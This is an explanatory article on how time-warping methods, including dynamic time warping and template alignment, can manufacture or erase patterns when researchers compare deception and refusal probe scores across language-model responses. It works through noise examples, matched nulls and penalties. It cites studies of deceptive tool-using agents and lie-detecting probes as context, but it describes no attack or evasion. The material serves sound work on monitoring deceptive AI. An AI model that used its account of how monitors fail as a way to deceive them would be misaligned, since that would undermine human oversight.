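# How time warping can create or remove safety-relevant patterns in model activations

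## What does it mean to warp activation traces, and why do it?

Time warping methods shift, stretch or compress sequences that run at different speeds to fit them onto a common time axis. Speech engineers adopted them because speakers differ in pace, and neuroscientists use them to compare recordings of the same task across trials. AI safety researchers face the same problem with large language models. A language model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at every token each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers examine these activations for signs of things that may not be apparent in the text, such as deception. To generalize about these signs, they have to compare many responses that differ in length and pace, so they need a rule for matching the tokens of one response to those of another. A rule with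 too much freedom can create a pattern that the responses never shared or erase real differences between them.

Activations are usually measured with a probe, a trained readout that turns the activations at one token into a single number, the probe score. For example, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed a direction in the activations of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that points from honest examples towards deceptive ones. A token's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. A trace is the sequence of values, one per token, that a measurement of the activations gives for one response. Detection often doesn't need the whole sequence. In one of their schemes, Bajwa and Poesio averaged the token scores over the response, and *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using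 agents, scores a whole trajectory by its highest token score. Averages and maximums can be compared across responses without aligning the traces, but they don't show when the score rose. Showing that a deception signal precedes the lie, or that it fades after a self-correction, requires the traces themselves.

### Why token 50 is not always token 50

Suppose a model declines the same request twice. Response A has 60 tokens and begins to refuse at token 15. Response B has 150 tokens because it first restates the request at length, and it begins to refuse at token 50. In both responses, the probe score starts at 0, jumps to 1 for the first ten tokens of the refusal, and then returns to 0. A localised change like this is called an event. The event covers tokens 15 to 24 in A and tokens 50 to 59 in B. At token 50, the score is 0 in A, which is suggesting alternatives by then, and 1 in B. The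 two responses look different at that token, even though the score changes in the same way in both when the refusal starts.

Reasoning steps present the same difficulty as tokens. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, point out that the second step of one solution may set up the problem while the second step of another already contains the main calculation. Statisticians have general terms for this kind of difference. *Functional Data Analysis* (2023), an introduction to the statistics of whole curves, distinguishes amplitude variation (how high a curve goes) from phase variation (when it gets there). Comparing curves at the same time t makes sense only if t corresponds to the same thing in each curve.

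Misalignment distorts averages most. The plain average of A and B has two humps of height 0.5, a value that neither response ever took. If ten such responses have events that do not overlap, their average is a plateau of height 0.1 across a hundred token positions, which makes it hard to tell that every response jumped sharply to 1. The same thing happens with children's growth curves, because growth spurts come at different ages. In *Curve alignment by moments* (2007), the average has considerably more extreme peaks and troughs once the curves are aligned. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, add that misalignment often inflates the variance and blurs the structure of the data, and they call separating timing from height a difficult problem.

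The motive for warping is a good one, and an example from neuroscience shows that alignment can matter in practice. *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* (Williams, Poole et al., 2020) cites earlier work on smell in which researchers could underestimate the temporal precision of neural responses by a factor of two to four by aligning recordings to the delivery of the odour instead of the animal's inhalation.

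### Three kinds of alignment

Every alignment discussed below is defined by a warping function for each response. The function maps each token position to a position on the common time axis. It can stretch some passages and compress others, but it never places a later token before an earlier one. Kinds of alignment differ in how much freedom the function has and in what determines its shape.

Rescaling to percent of length has no free parameters. It moves token t of a T-token response to position (t − 1)/(T − 1), so every response runs from 0 to 100 percent. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of alignment to read activations at fixed percentages of a model's reasoning. In the example, rescaling partly aligns the event, which now covers roughly 24 to 39 percent of A and 33 to 39 percent of B. The two spans overlap, but they start at different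 places and have different widths, even though the event lasted ten tokens in both responses. Rescaling is right if everything in a long response takes proportionally longer, but B is long for another reason.

An analyst can instead lock the responses to a marker in the text, such as the first word of the refusal, and count tokens from there. Tokens 15 of A and 50 of B then both become token 0, and the average shows the jump at its full height. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, do this with the steps of an agent, counting back from the first step that reveals whether the agent will be honest or deceptive. Correspondence is exact only at the marker and may drift with distance from it, and a response without the marker has no place on the axis. With two markers one can also stretch the passage between them to a common length. Williams and colleagues observe that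 the choice of an alignment point can be "challenging and subjective", which is a fair warning. But once an analyst has fixed the marker, the scores themselves have no influence on the alignment. (An analyst who tries several markers and keeps the one with the sharpest average has given the scores an influence after all.)

Flexible alignment deliberately gives up that independence by fitting the warping functions to the traces themselves. An algorithm searches for the warps that make the traces match best. Williams and colleagues order the possible warps by complexity. A shift slides the whole trace left or right. A linear warp also stretches or compresses it uniformly. A piecewise linear warp may change its rate of stretching at one or more points, which they call knots, and a fully nonlinear warp may change it anywhere. The table gives how many numbers an algorithm has to fit for each response.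 Each knot adds two, its position in the response and its position on the common axis.

| Alignment | What settles it | Numbers fitted per response |
|---|---|---|
| Percent of length | the length of the response | none |
| Marker | a place in the text | none |
| Shift | the trace | 1 |
| Linear | the trace | 2 |
| Piecewise linear, one knot | the trace | 4 |
| Dynamic time warping | the trace | an entire path |

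### Dynamic time warping, step by step

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is the standard algorithm for the last row. Given two traces, it finds the order-preserving matching of their tokens with the lowest total mismatch. Take x with M tokens and y with N tokens, and let c(i,j) be the cost of matching token i of x with token j of y. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, use the squared difference of the two values, and the example below does too. Let D(i,j) be the lowest total cost of matching the first i tokens of x with the first j tokens of y. A matching can arrive at the pair (i,j) in only three ways, each with its own cost up to that point:

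- D(i−1,j−1) if both traces have just moved on by one token
- D(i,j−1) if y alone has moved on while x stood still
- D(i−1,j) if x alone has moved on

To get D(i,j), the algorithm takes the cheapest of the three and adds c(i,j), the cost of the new pair. It keeps the results in a table that starts from a zero in its corner, D(0,0). Every other border value is infinite, so that no matching can start anywhere else. When the algorithm has filled the whole table, D(M,N) is the DTW distance, and tracing the choices back from that corner recovers the path, that is, the list of matched pairs.

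Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, a work on robot control, list the three constraints that every path obeys:

- The endpoints match: the path begins at the pair (1,1) and ends at (M,N).
- The order stays: neither index ever decreases along the path.
- The path skips no position: each step raises i, j or both by exactly one.

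The last constraint prevents DTW from dropping a token that matches poorly. DTW stretches a trace by matching one of its tokens with several consecutive tokens in the other trace.

Now take x = (0,1,0,0,0) and y = (0,0,0,1,0), two traces with the same one-token event, two tokens apart. Position by position, they disagree at the second token and at the fourth, and the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The recurrence gives the following values of D:

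| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 0 | y₄ = 1 | y₅ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₅ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The corner value is 0. The path that produces it is (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,4), (3,5), (4,5), (5,5). It matches the first token of x to the three opening zeros of y, then matches the two events to each other, then matches the last token of y to the last three tokens of x. Along this path, both traces become (0,0,0,1,0,0,0), so the distance doesn't reflect that one event came later than the other. Only the path shows this difference, and an analyst might not report the path.

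Two traces of five tokens admit 321 different warping paths, and two traces of a hundred tokens admit more than 10⁷⁴. Analysts therefore often limit how far a path may stray by using a Sakoe-Chiba band, which forbids pairs with |i − j| greater than some width w. In the example, a band of width 1 rules out the pair (2,4) and the distance goes back to 2, while a band of width 2 still allows the events to be matched. Ratanamahatana and Keogh varied the width on seven collections of time series, assigning each series to the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW, and accuracy peaked at widths between 1 and 10 percent of the length. On four collections with series of unequal length, they also found that resampling all the series to one length before running DTW made no significant difference to accuracy, so differences in length are a poor reason to prefer comparing the raw sequences directly.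 Unlike simple rescaling, DTW can stretch some parts of a series more than others. Both results concern classification, and a band that works well for classifying series may not be safe for averaging them.

### Where the template comes from

With hundreds of responses, matching every pair of traces would give many separate alignments and no common axis. The analyst therefore aligns all the traces to one reference trace, called the template. The analyst can choose the template beforehand, for example an idealised jump from 0 to 1, but more often estimates it from the same responses. Estimating it is circular, because a good template requires aligned traces and aligning the traces requires a template.

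The usual solution is to alternate between estimating the template and estimating the warping functions. Williams and colleagues start with no warping, so in the basic version of their method the first template is the plain average. They then hold the template fixed and search, for each response separately, for the warping function that brings the template closest to its trace. Next they hold the warping functions fixed and recompute the template as the trace that best fits all the responses under those warps. They repeat the two steps until the total squared mismatch stops falling. Neither step can raise the mismatch, so under mild conditions the procedure converges. Barycenter averaging is a closely related method for DTW. *An Unsupervised Probability Model for Speech-to-Translation Alignment of Low-Resource Languages* (2016) describes it as a procedure that picks one of the sequences as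 a skeleton, aligns all the others to it, replaces each point of the skeleton with the mean of the values matched to it, and repeats.

With the two short traces above, one round is enough. If x is the skeleton, its second position collects the two ones and every other position collects only zeros, so the new template is (0,1,0,0,0), with the event at full height. The plain average is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). If y is the skeleton, the template is (0,0,0,1,0), with the event two tokens later. The event's height in the template is therefore determined by the data here, but its position depends on the arbitrary choice of starting sequence. Real traces may differ in height as well as timing, and then it is uncertain how to divide the variation between the two. According to *Review of Clustering Methods for Functional Data* (2022), the division depends heavily on what one already knows about how each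 kind of variation arises.

A falling mismatch is also no proof that the responses had an event in common, because fitted warps can fit noise.

### A case with nothing to find

The noise-only example tests how much an alignment contributes by itself, using data that contain no real pattern. Every response has 100 tokens, and every score is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The responses therefore contain no events and are unrelated to one another. They also all have the same length, so there is no practical need to align them.

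Simple theory predicts the cross-trace consistency before any warping. Cross-trace consistency is any measure of how much the traces agree, such as their mean pairwise correlation or the height of their average. The correlation between two responses is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 0.1. The average of N responses has a standard deviation of 1/√N at each token, which is 0.2 for 25 responses and 0.1 for 100. The squared distance between two responses averages 2 per token, or about 200 in total. Any clear common shape that appears after aligning such data therefore comes from the alignment.

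Unlike independent noise, real probe scores are correlated from token to token. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, and a passage that is evasive at one word is usually evasive at the next. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers indirect support. It cut off a model's reasoning at every sentence boundary, forced an answer there, and found that honest and deceptive answers came in runs of consecutive sentences, with longer runs for honest answers. Because it tested answers at sentence boundaries, it doesn't measure the correlation between probe scores at consecutive tokens. That correlation strongly affects how similar unrelated responses look. If each score correlates at 0.9 with the one before it, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the scores of two unrelated 100-token responses will typically show a chance correlation of around 0.3 instead of 0.1, even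 before warping. Slowly varying scores also produce humps many tokens wide with no event behind them, which independent noise almost never does.

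## Why does flexible warping make unrelated traces agree?

The five-token traces x = (0,1,0,0,0) and y = (0,0,0,1,0) have a correlation of −0.25 when compared position by position, because the 1 in each trace lines up with a 0 in the other. DTW makes the two traces identical, which raises their correlation to 1. That is correct if the two 1s mark the same event. But DTW uses only the values, so it would produce the same correlation if both 1s occurred by chance.

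Suppose two five-token traces are flat except for a single 1, placed at random and independently in each. The 1s coincide in 5 of the 25 equally likely combinations (20 percent). DTW produces a perfect correlation in 11 (44 percent): the 9 where neither 1 is at an end of its trace, and the 2 where both are at the same end. With 100 tokens, the 1s coincide in only 1 percent of combinations, but DTW produces a perfect correlation in 96 percent. At that length, perfect agreement after warping is almost no evidence that the traces are related.

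DTW can make unrelated traces agree because it searches many ways of matching them and keeps the best one. Most of the candidates may match badly, as unrelated traces should, but the analyst sees only the best match, which is good by chance even if the traces have no real relationship.

### How good is the best chance match?

Climate researchers face this problem whenever they compare records with uncertain dates, since moving the dates a little often improves the match. Haam and Huybers (2010), in *A test for the presence of covariance between time-uncertain series of data*, start with a record that has a single data point, with the value 1. They compare it with a record of noise, drawn independently at each date from the standard normal distribution. If the date of the point is certain, the covariance is the noise value at that date, which exceeds 1.64 five percent of the time. If the point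 could belong to any of three dates and the analyst picks the best match, the covariance is the largest of three noise values. The same arithmetic applies when an alignment can match a one-token event to any of three tokens in another response.

Let m be the number of placements and Φ(c) the probability that a standard normal draw is at most c. The best match is at most c only if all m draws are, and for independent draws this has probability Φ(c)^m. A five percent test needs the value of c at which that probability equals 0.95, so

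c = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/m)).

| Placements m | Critical value c | Average best match | Chance that the best match exceeds 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 40% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 2.51 | 99% |

The last column applies to an analyst who searches over placements but keeps the threshold meant for a single try. With ten placements, 40 percent of comparisons with pure noise would pass.

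A shift is the mildest kind of flexible alignment. In the noise-only example, sliding one 100-token response against another by up to 10 tokens in either direction gives 21 placements. If we ignore the few tokens that slide off the ends, the best of the 21 correlations averages about 0.19, and the five percent threshold rises from 0.16 to about 0.28.

The critical value rises by only 0.7 between 10 and 100 placements. DTW inflates agreement much more than a shift does because it can change the alignment all along the trace. Suppose an alignment can move each ten-token passage of a response one token back, one token forward or not at all, with short gaps between passages to absorb the stretching. Each passage then contributes the best of three chance matches, which averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. For ten tokens, one standard deviation is a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32,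 so the average correlation across passages is roughly 0.85 × 0.32 = 0.27.

That result does not depend on the number of passages. Two unrelated 1,000-token traces typically show a chance correlation of 0.03 before warping, and these one-token adjustments would still raise it to about 0.27. Longer responses therefore offer some protection against a search over shifts, whose gains shrink with length, but none against a warp that can make more adjustments as the response gets longer.

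The formula assumes independent placements, but a typical DTW path shares nearly all of its matched pairs with many others, so the number of paths should not be used as m. For two 100-token traces, m would be at least 10⁷⁴, and the formula would give a match 18 standard deviations above zero, which is an impossible correlation of 1.8. A related problem is that the DTW distance is itself the solution of an optimisation, which makes its sampling distribution difficult to derive. Duy (2022) describes this problem in *Statistical Inference for the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* and proposes a method for computing a valid p-value. Simulation avoids the derivation, as long as the simulated traces resemble the real ones.

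### What smoothness changes

The most important resemblance between the traces is how smoothly they move. Haam and Huybers extend their small case to noise in which each value has correlation r with the one before it. Neighbouring placements then give nearly the same value, so trying three of them raises the best match by less than three independent tries would. As r approaches 1, the critical value for three placements falls from 2.12 towards 1.64. At r = 1 the noise becomes a random walk and the test no longer applies. For the same reason, timing adjustments much shorter than the time over which a series stays correlated hardly change the best match.

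Smooth traces are still no safer, because the critical value is measured in standard deviations and smoothness makes each standard deviation larger. At r = 0.9, unrelated 100-token traces have a chance correlation of around 0.3, about what ten or eleven independent tokens would give. The five percent threshold for a single comparison is then about 0.5, before any search. An analyst who simulated independent noise and correctly allowed for 21 shifts would set the threshold at 0.28, which unrelated smooth traces would exceed nearly one time in five even without shifting.

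### When extra freedom starts to fit noise

Williams and colleagues simulated 100 noisy recordings of one neuron, each with the same bump of activity shifted by a known random amount, and fitted three kinds of warp to them. The shift-only model recovered an accurate template, and its fitted shifts closely tracked the true ones. A linear warp, which has one more parameter per recording, did slightly worse. DTW with barycenter averaging returned a noisy template and warping paths far more complicated than the plain shifts behind the data. The researchers fitted all three without the usual penalties on complexity. Because the recordings shared a real bump, the simulation shows DTW blurring an existing pattern, but it doesn't test whether alignment can create a peak from noise alone.

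Their second, harder simulation consisted of spike trains, the records of when neurons fire, for 5 neurons over 150 time bins and 75 trials. The true warp on each trial was piecewise linear with one knot. Over 40 random splits of the data, they fitted each model to one part and scored it on a held-out part by R², the share of the variance the model explains. Even the true model reached only about 0.131, since individual spikes are largely random. The one-knot model averaged 0.113. Shifts and linear warps were too simple to recover the fine timing, and adding a second knot caused no substantial overfitting.

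In this case, it was right to give the warp more freedom, up to the complexity of the true warp. The fit to the training data could not have shown where to stop, because a warp with an extra knot can always fit that data at least as well. A training R² far above what the true model can reach would be a sure sign of fitted noise, but nobody knows that limit for real recordings. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using R² to compare models and urge caution about its absolute size.

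In *Time warping reveals hidden features of neuronal population responses*, a commentary on this work, Okun (2020) finds it counterintuitive that a restricted set of warps fits neural populations substantially better than DTW does, and attributes this to the randomness of spiking. The result is less surprising if a good fit means predicting data that wasn't used to fit the warp. A more flexible warp reproduces more of the randomness in the data it was fitted to, and that randomness does not recur in new data.

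In real recordings, added flexibility began to hurt sooner than it did with the simulated spikes. Dhesi and Onken (2022), in *Preprocessing Data of Varying Trial Duration with Linear Time Warping*, used recordings of 23 neurons in the visual cortex of mice over 69 trials. The mice walked down a virtual corridor to a reward at their own pace, so the trials differed in length. After stretching all the trials to one length, the researchers fitted shifts, linear warps and piecewise linear warps with increasing numbers of knots. Linear warps, which have one more parameter per trial than shifts, clearly beat them on held-out data. They also beat the warps with knots, which overfitted. The simulated spikes had required a knot, so the right amount of flexibility depends on the data.

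Even after linear warping, which scored best, Dhesi and Onken found a very large oscillation around the ninth second, in the part of the activity that their model classes as noise. Nothing happening in the corridor at that point could explain it. They could not find it in other subsets of the recordings and concluded that it was probably an artefact of this one warped subset.

How far these results carry over to probe scores depends on the noise. Williams and colleagues say that DTW averaging can work very well on data with little noise and complicated differences in timing, but they describe neural data as mostly noisy, with simple differences in timing. A probe score is a continuous number at every token and may well be less noisy than a spike train, in which case a given warp would overfit it less. The analyst has to check whether the traces at hand are in fact less noisy.

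### Running the same warp on unrelated traces

A matched null measures how much agreement the analysis would find in unrelated traces. Held-out tests can rank warps, but they don't measure this. The analyst generates traces that lack the claimed pattern but are otherwise similar, repeats the entire analysis on them, and compares the real result with the best matches from those traces.

Suppose that 25 refusals have a mean pairwise correlation of 0.05 before warping and 0.45 after. The analyst generates 999 sets of 25 unrelated traces, with the same lengths and the same correlation between neighbouring tokens as the real ones. For each set, the analyst estimates a new template and warps the traces to it, using the same method and penalties as for the real traces. If 120 of the 999 sets reach 0.45, the p-value is (120 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.121, so warping noise could plausibly explain the rise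 from 0.05 to 0.45. Comparing 0.45 with the correlation of unwarped noise would not show this. The lengths have to match because longer traces can be warped into agreement in more ways. DTW matched the single 1s in 44 percent of cases at five tokens and in 96 percent at a hundred.

Haam and Huybers simulate the unrelated traces. They keep one of the two real records and replace the other with random series. To give these the right smoothness, they estimate the correlations between every pair of time points from the record they are replacing, take the Cholesky factor (a matrix square root) of the resulting matrix, and multiply it by independent normal noise. For each random series, they search all permitted timings again and record the highest covariance. They standardise the record again after each timing adjustment because stretching it by interpolation slightly changes its mean and variance,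 which would make these maxima a little too high. They also tried using the average covariance over all permitted timings, but gave it up because it was often close to zero when the timing was very uncertain, even for records that really did vary together.

Analysts can instead shift real traces in time, which requires no model of the noise. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, study two data streams that show a burst at about the same time. They compare the evidence for the coincidence with the evidence from pairs of windows taken at different times, which preserves the dependence within each stream. The p-value is the share of these pairs whose evidence is at least as strong. The measure of evidence can be any function of the two windows, so it could include a warping step if the analyst repeats that step for every pair. Liang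 and colleagues prove limits on the rate of false positives for finite data, and the guarantee is most useful for events near the middle of the recording. It assumes that the streams are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour does not change over time.

Responses from a language model probably violate that assumption, because an opening sentence differs from a conclusion and a probe score may drift between them. Re-pairing handles drift better. To test whether a deception score and a second measurement rise together within a response, the analyst pairs the score from one response with the second measurement from another and warps the new pairs in the same way. The opening of one response is still matched with the opening of another, so the null includes any drift the responses share. However, re-pairing needs enough responses. Three allow only six pairings, so the p-value can't fall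 below 1/6.

The null data must also lack the specific effect being claimed. Williams and colleagues describe a simple null, which they did not apply in their own study, where every simulated trial follows the plain trial average with no warping. This null suits a claim that timing varies from trial to trial, but not a claim that the responses share a hidden event, because all the simulated trials are built from the same average.

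### A stalagmite and the sun

The choice of null reversed a published conclusion about the Dongge Cave record from China. Oxygen isotopes in a stalagmite from the cave record the monsoon. In 2005, Wang and colleagues compared this record with atmospheric radiocarbon, which varies with solar activity. By shifting the stalagmite's dates within their margins of error, they reached a correlation of 0.3 and proposed that the sun influences the Asian monsoon. Looking at the two curves didn't settle the question, because some scientists told Haam and Huybers that the relationship was plain to see and others told them that there was plainly none.

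The series has 889 data points at ten-year intervals. Of these, 48 have independently uncertain dates, and the dating uncertainty averages about 70 years. The radiocarbon values stay correlated for about 200 years, so the 889 points are equivalent to only about 45 independent ones. If the dates were fixed, the threshold for a one-sided five percent test would be roughly 1.64/√45, or 0.25, so a correlation of 0.3 would pass.

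But the dates were not fixed, and at a ten-year resolution they allow about 6 × 10⁵⁵ different timings of the record. Haam and Huybers reduced the problem by considering only the earliest, central and latest value of each date. That still left far too many combinations, so they drew random subsets of increasing size. Adding timings can never lower the best chance match, so they could stop once the threshold passed 0.3. It had passed 0.3 by 140,000 timings, so the correlation is not significant at the 95 percent level.

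The cave researchers do not conclude that the sun has no effect on the monsoon. They tested only for a linear relationship without delay between the two records, and failing to reject chance does not show that chance was responsible. But the result does mean that the correlation of 0.3 can't be used as evidence of a link. A tuned match between two probe-score traces should be treated the same way. It is usually even weaker evidence, because the dating errors limited how far the cave researchers could move each point, and probe-score traces usually have no such limit.

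### What a matched null can miss

A simulated null reproduces only the properties the analyst thought to include. The standard method copies the correlation between tokens and draws normally distributed values. If a real probe score stays near zero and occasionally jumps, the simulated traces will have gentle waves instead, and DTW may match sudden jumps much more easily than waves. Haam and Huybers point to simulations that also copy the distribution of the values, though their test still requires series whose behaviour is stable over time.

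A null based on real data can also be too strict. If the traces contain a real event twenty tokens wide, the event raises the correlation that the analyst measures between neighbouring tokens. Traces simulated with that correlation then have wide humps that align well, which may push the threshold too high for the real event to pass. The analyst could avoid this by estimating the correlation from comparable responses without the event, but would need to know which responses those are.

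Passing the test shows only that the traces agree more than the null traces do. If every response opens with the same polite phrase, the scores over that phrase will agree, and the whole set may pass even though the supposed deception signal in the middle is noise. Checking individual sections of the path can help. *Estimating the Reliability of Dynamic Time Warping Alignments Using Circumstantial Evidence* (2026) takes short sections of a DTW path and realigns the corresponding part of the cost table with a variant of DTW that has more freedom in where it starts and ends. If the new path agrees with the old one, the section counts as reliable. On 19 benchmarks that mix matching and non-matching regions, the check separated reliable from unreliable regions with an AUROC of 0.970, meaning that a randomly chosen reliable region scored higher than a randomly chosen unreliable one 97 percent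 of the time. The agreement is still circumstantial evidence, because two accidental humps of similar shape might produce a path as stable as one produced by a real event.

Finally, the null accounts only for the search that the analyst reruns. If someone tried five probes, three templates and two band widths before choosing the published combination, a null that reruns only that combination will understate how much agreement chance can produce.

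### Penalties and narrow windows

The other remedy is to allow less warping in the first place. Williams and colleagues add to the squared mismatch a penalty on the area between the warping function and the line of no warping,

μ ∫ |u(t) − t| dt,

where time runs from 0 to 1, u is the warping function, and the analyst chooses the strength μ. In the five-token example, aligning the two 1s takes a shift of two steps out of four, which is 0.5 on this scale. The shift costs 0.5μ and removes a mismatch of 2, so it pays only if μ is below 4. If the two bumps had a height of 0.5, aligning them would remove a mismatch of only 0.5, and it would pay only if μ were below 1. A penalty between 1 and 4 therefore aligns the tall bumps and leaves the small ones alone. That is helpful if noise is small and events are large. A faint but real event would stay unaligned along with the noise.

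A second penalty in the same method keeps the template smooth. It grows with the template's squared second differences, which measure how sharply the template bends from one time point to the next. An isolated one-token spike of height 1 has second differences of 1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6, while a gradual rise to the same height over many tokens adds very little. The penalty therefore discourages templates made of accidental spikes, but it also flattens any real event that lasts a single token. The researchers set the strengths of both penalties partly by eye and use held-out data to check for overfitting and underfitting.

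A window limits the size of the warp directly. For their recordings of rats pressing a lever, Williams and colleagues allowed no shift of more than 10 percent of a trial. The Sakoe-Chiba band does the same for DTW. With one randomly placed 1 in each of two 100-token traces, the effect of the band is easy to calculate:

| Band width in tokens | Unrelated pairs with a correlation of 1 after DTW |
|---|---|
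| 0 (no warping) | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 19.5% |
| no band | 96.1% |

Narrow warping bands greatly reduce chance agreement, but the widths that worked best for classifying time series, 1 to 10 percent, still make perfect agreement by chance three to twenty times as common.

A band also excludes real matches. The two refusals of 60 and 150 tokens can't be aligned within a narrow band without rescaling, because any complete path has to end at the pair (60,150), 90 tokens off the diagonal. If both are rescaled to 100 positions, the refusals begin about 9 positions apart. A band of width 5 would be too narrow to match those starting points, while a band of width 10 would allow the match but would also let one in five unrelated pairs agree perfectly. An analyst who knows from the text roughly how far apart refusals begin can use that distance to set the width. If the analyst instead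 widens the band until the average looks sharp, the width is also fitted to the traces, and the same search would have to be repeated when computing the null.

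## How can aligning to a template put the template into noise?

Researchers usually publish the average trace because it shows where a probe score rises and by how much. The average of unrelated noise should be flat, but if the analyst first aligns every response to a template, the average takes on the template's shape. Structural biologists call this effect "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration in which images containing only noise were aligned to a portrait of Einstein and the portrait appeared in their average.

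Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, set out the procedure. The analyst has M observations y₁, …, y_M and believes that each is a noisy, shifted copy of a template x. For each observation, the analyst finds the shift R_i at which the template matches it best, meaning that the sum of products ⟨y_i, T_ℓ x⟩ is largest, where T_ℓ moves a trace by ℓ positions. The analyst then undoes that shift and averages:

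x̂ = (1/M) Σ T_{−R_i} y_i.

The shifts are cyclic, so values that leave at one end re-enter at the other. The procedure discards no observation and alters no value.

### A peak made of noise

In the noise-only example, each response has 100 independent scores. If the template is 1 at token 50 and 0 everywhere else, the sum of products is just the score that lands on token 50, so the best shift puts the response's highest score there. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the average trace has a peak of about 2.51 at token 50. Shifting doesn't change the sum of a response's scores, which is zero on average, so the other 99 tokens in the average trace must be about −0.03 each to offset the peak.

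| Responses | Height of the false peak | Standard error at the peak | Typical noise at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.51 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 2.51 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.51 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

More data make the false peak look more certain. With 400 responses, the peak is more than a hundred standard errors above zero. The standard error correctly measures how much the peak would vary if someone repeated the analysis on fresh noise, but the peak would appear every time. For the same reason, splitting the data doesn't expose the error if both halves use the same template. Two halves of 200 responses would each show a peak of 2.51, give or take 0.03, at token 50.

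A template can also be a plateau. Suppose the analyst uses the idealised refusal from the first example, a jump from 0 to 1 that lasts ten tokens. The alignment finds the ten-token passage with the highest mean in each response. The mean of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.32. There are 100 such passages, but they overlap, so the best one is on average between 1.54 standard deviations above zero (the best of ten separate passages) and 2.51 (the best of 100 independent ones). The average trace therefore shows a plateau ten tokens long, with a mean height between 0.49 and 0.79. Its edges are also distinct, because the alignment would have moved the window if there had been a higher score just outside it.

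The same problem arises when analysts use one of their own responses as the starting template, as in barycenter averaging. If that response is noise and they shift 400 other noise responses to match it, the average is roughly a copy of it at a quarter of its height. An analyst could easily mistake the copy for proof that the chosen response was typical.

Real probe scores vary smoothly from token to token. This makes the false peak lower but more believable, because even a one-token template then produces a hump several tokens wide.

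### Longer responses, taller peaks

The false peak is higher in longer responses because more tokens can be matched to the template's spike. For example, one model might write refusals of 100 tokens and another refusals of 400, with probe scores that are pure standard normal noise in both. Aligning each group to a spike then gives average peaks of 2.51 and 2.97. With 400 responses per group, the difference is about 16 standard errors. An analyst could mistake the effect of longer refusals for a stronger deception signal in the second model.

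Allowing both groups the same number of shifts removes the difference between them but not the false peak. If each response can move by at most ten tokens in either direction, the peak averages 1.89 at both lengths.

Rescaling the long responses to 100 positions is less dependable because the result depends on the method. Keeping every fourth score lowers the peak to 2.51, the same as in the short group. Averaging each block of four scores halves the standard deviation, so the peak falls to 1.25 and the longer responses seem to have the weaker signal. A matched null with each group's own lengths and the same rescaling would show how much of the difference noise could produce.

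### Which features of the template survive?

The spike example is easy because only one token matters. For templates in general, Balanov and colleagues describe the average as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which is possible for any trace. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The phases largely determine where a signal's peaks and edges are.

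Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of the average converge to the template's phases as the number of observations, M, grows, provided the noise is independent and normal and the template has no missing frequencies (apart from its overall mean). The mean squared error of each phase falls in proportion to 1/M. In the spike example, a typical phase is off by roughly 30 degrees with 25 responses and by 8 degrees with 400. The magnitudes converge to positive values, but not necessarily to the template's proportions. The average therefore has peaks and edges where the template does, although some may be too strong or too weak.

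Long traces give an even closer copy. If the template's strength is spread evenly enough over the frequencies, then for large M the average approaches the template itself, multiplied by

σ √(2 ln d),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the length, and the template is scaled so that its squares add up to 1. A one-token spike is the ideal case because all its waves are equally strong. The formula gives 3.03 for 100 tokens and 3.46 for 400. Both figures are higher than the exact averages of 2.51 and 2.97, since convergence is slow, but they show the same growth with length.

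How much of this applies to probe scores depends on the noise. The most general result guarantees only that the average of the aligned noise correlates positively with the template, for any noise with mean zero and a non-degenerate covariance. If two shifts give matches a and b, the better one is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. The first term averages to zero because both matches do, but the second is positive whenever the matches differ, so the better match is positive on average.

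The phases converge only under stronger conditions. They converge for independent noise that isn't normal, provided the traces are long. In simulations with uniform and Poisson noise, the phase error stopped falling when the traces had 8 positions but fell at the expected rate when they had 1,024. The phases also converge for correlated normal noise if the correlation wraps around, so that the first and last positions count as neighbours, but responses don't wrap around. If the correlation between two scores depends only on how many tokens separate them, their covariance matrix is Toeplitz, and with such noise the simulated phase errors levelled off. Smooth probe scores are therefore guaranteed to correlate positively with the template, but not to match its phases exactly.

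### The disputed HIV structure

The effect was central to a dispute in structural biology. In 2013, the journal PNAS published a three-dimensional structure of an HIV molecule, obtained with cryo-electron microscopy. This method combines many extremely noisy images of single particles, and researchers often use templates to find and align the particles. In four further PNAS publications, researchers disputed whether the images contained the molecule or only noise. According to Balanov and colleagues, the debate underlined the need for caution and cross-validation when fitting data to a predefined model, and researchers still disagree about which validation tools to trust.

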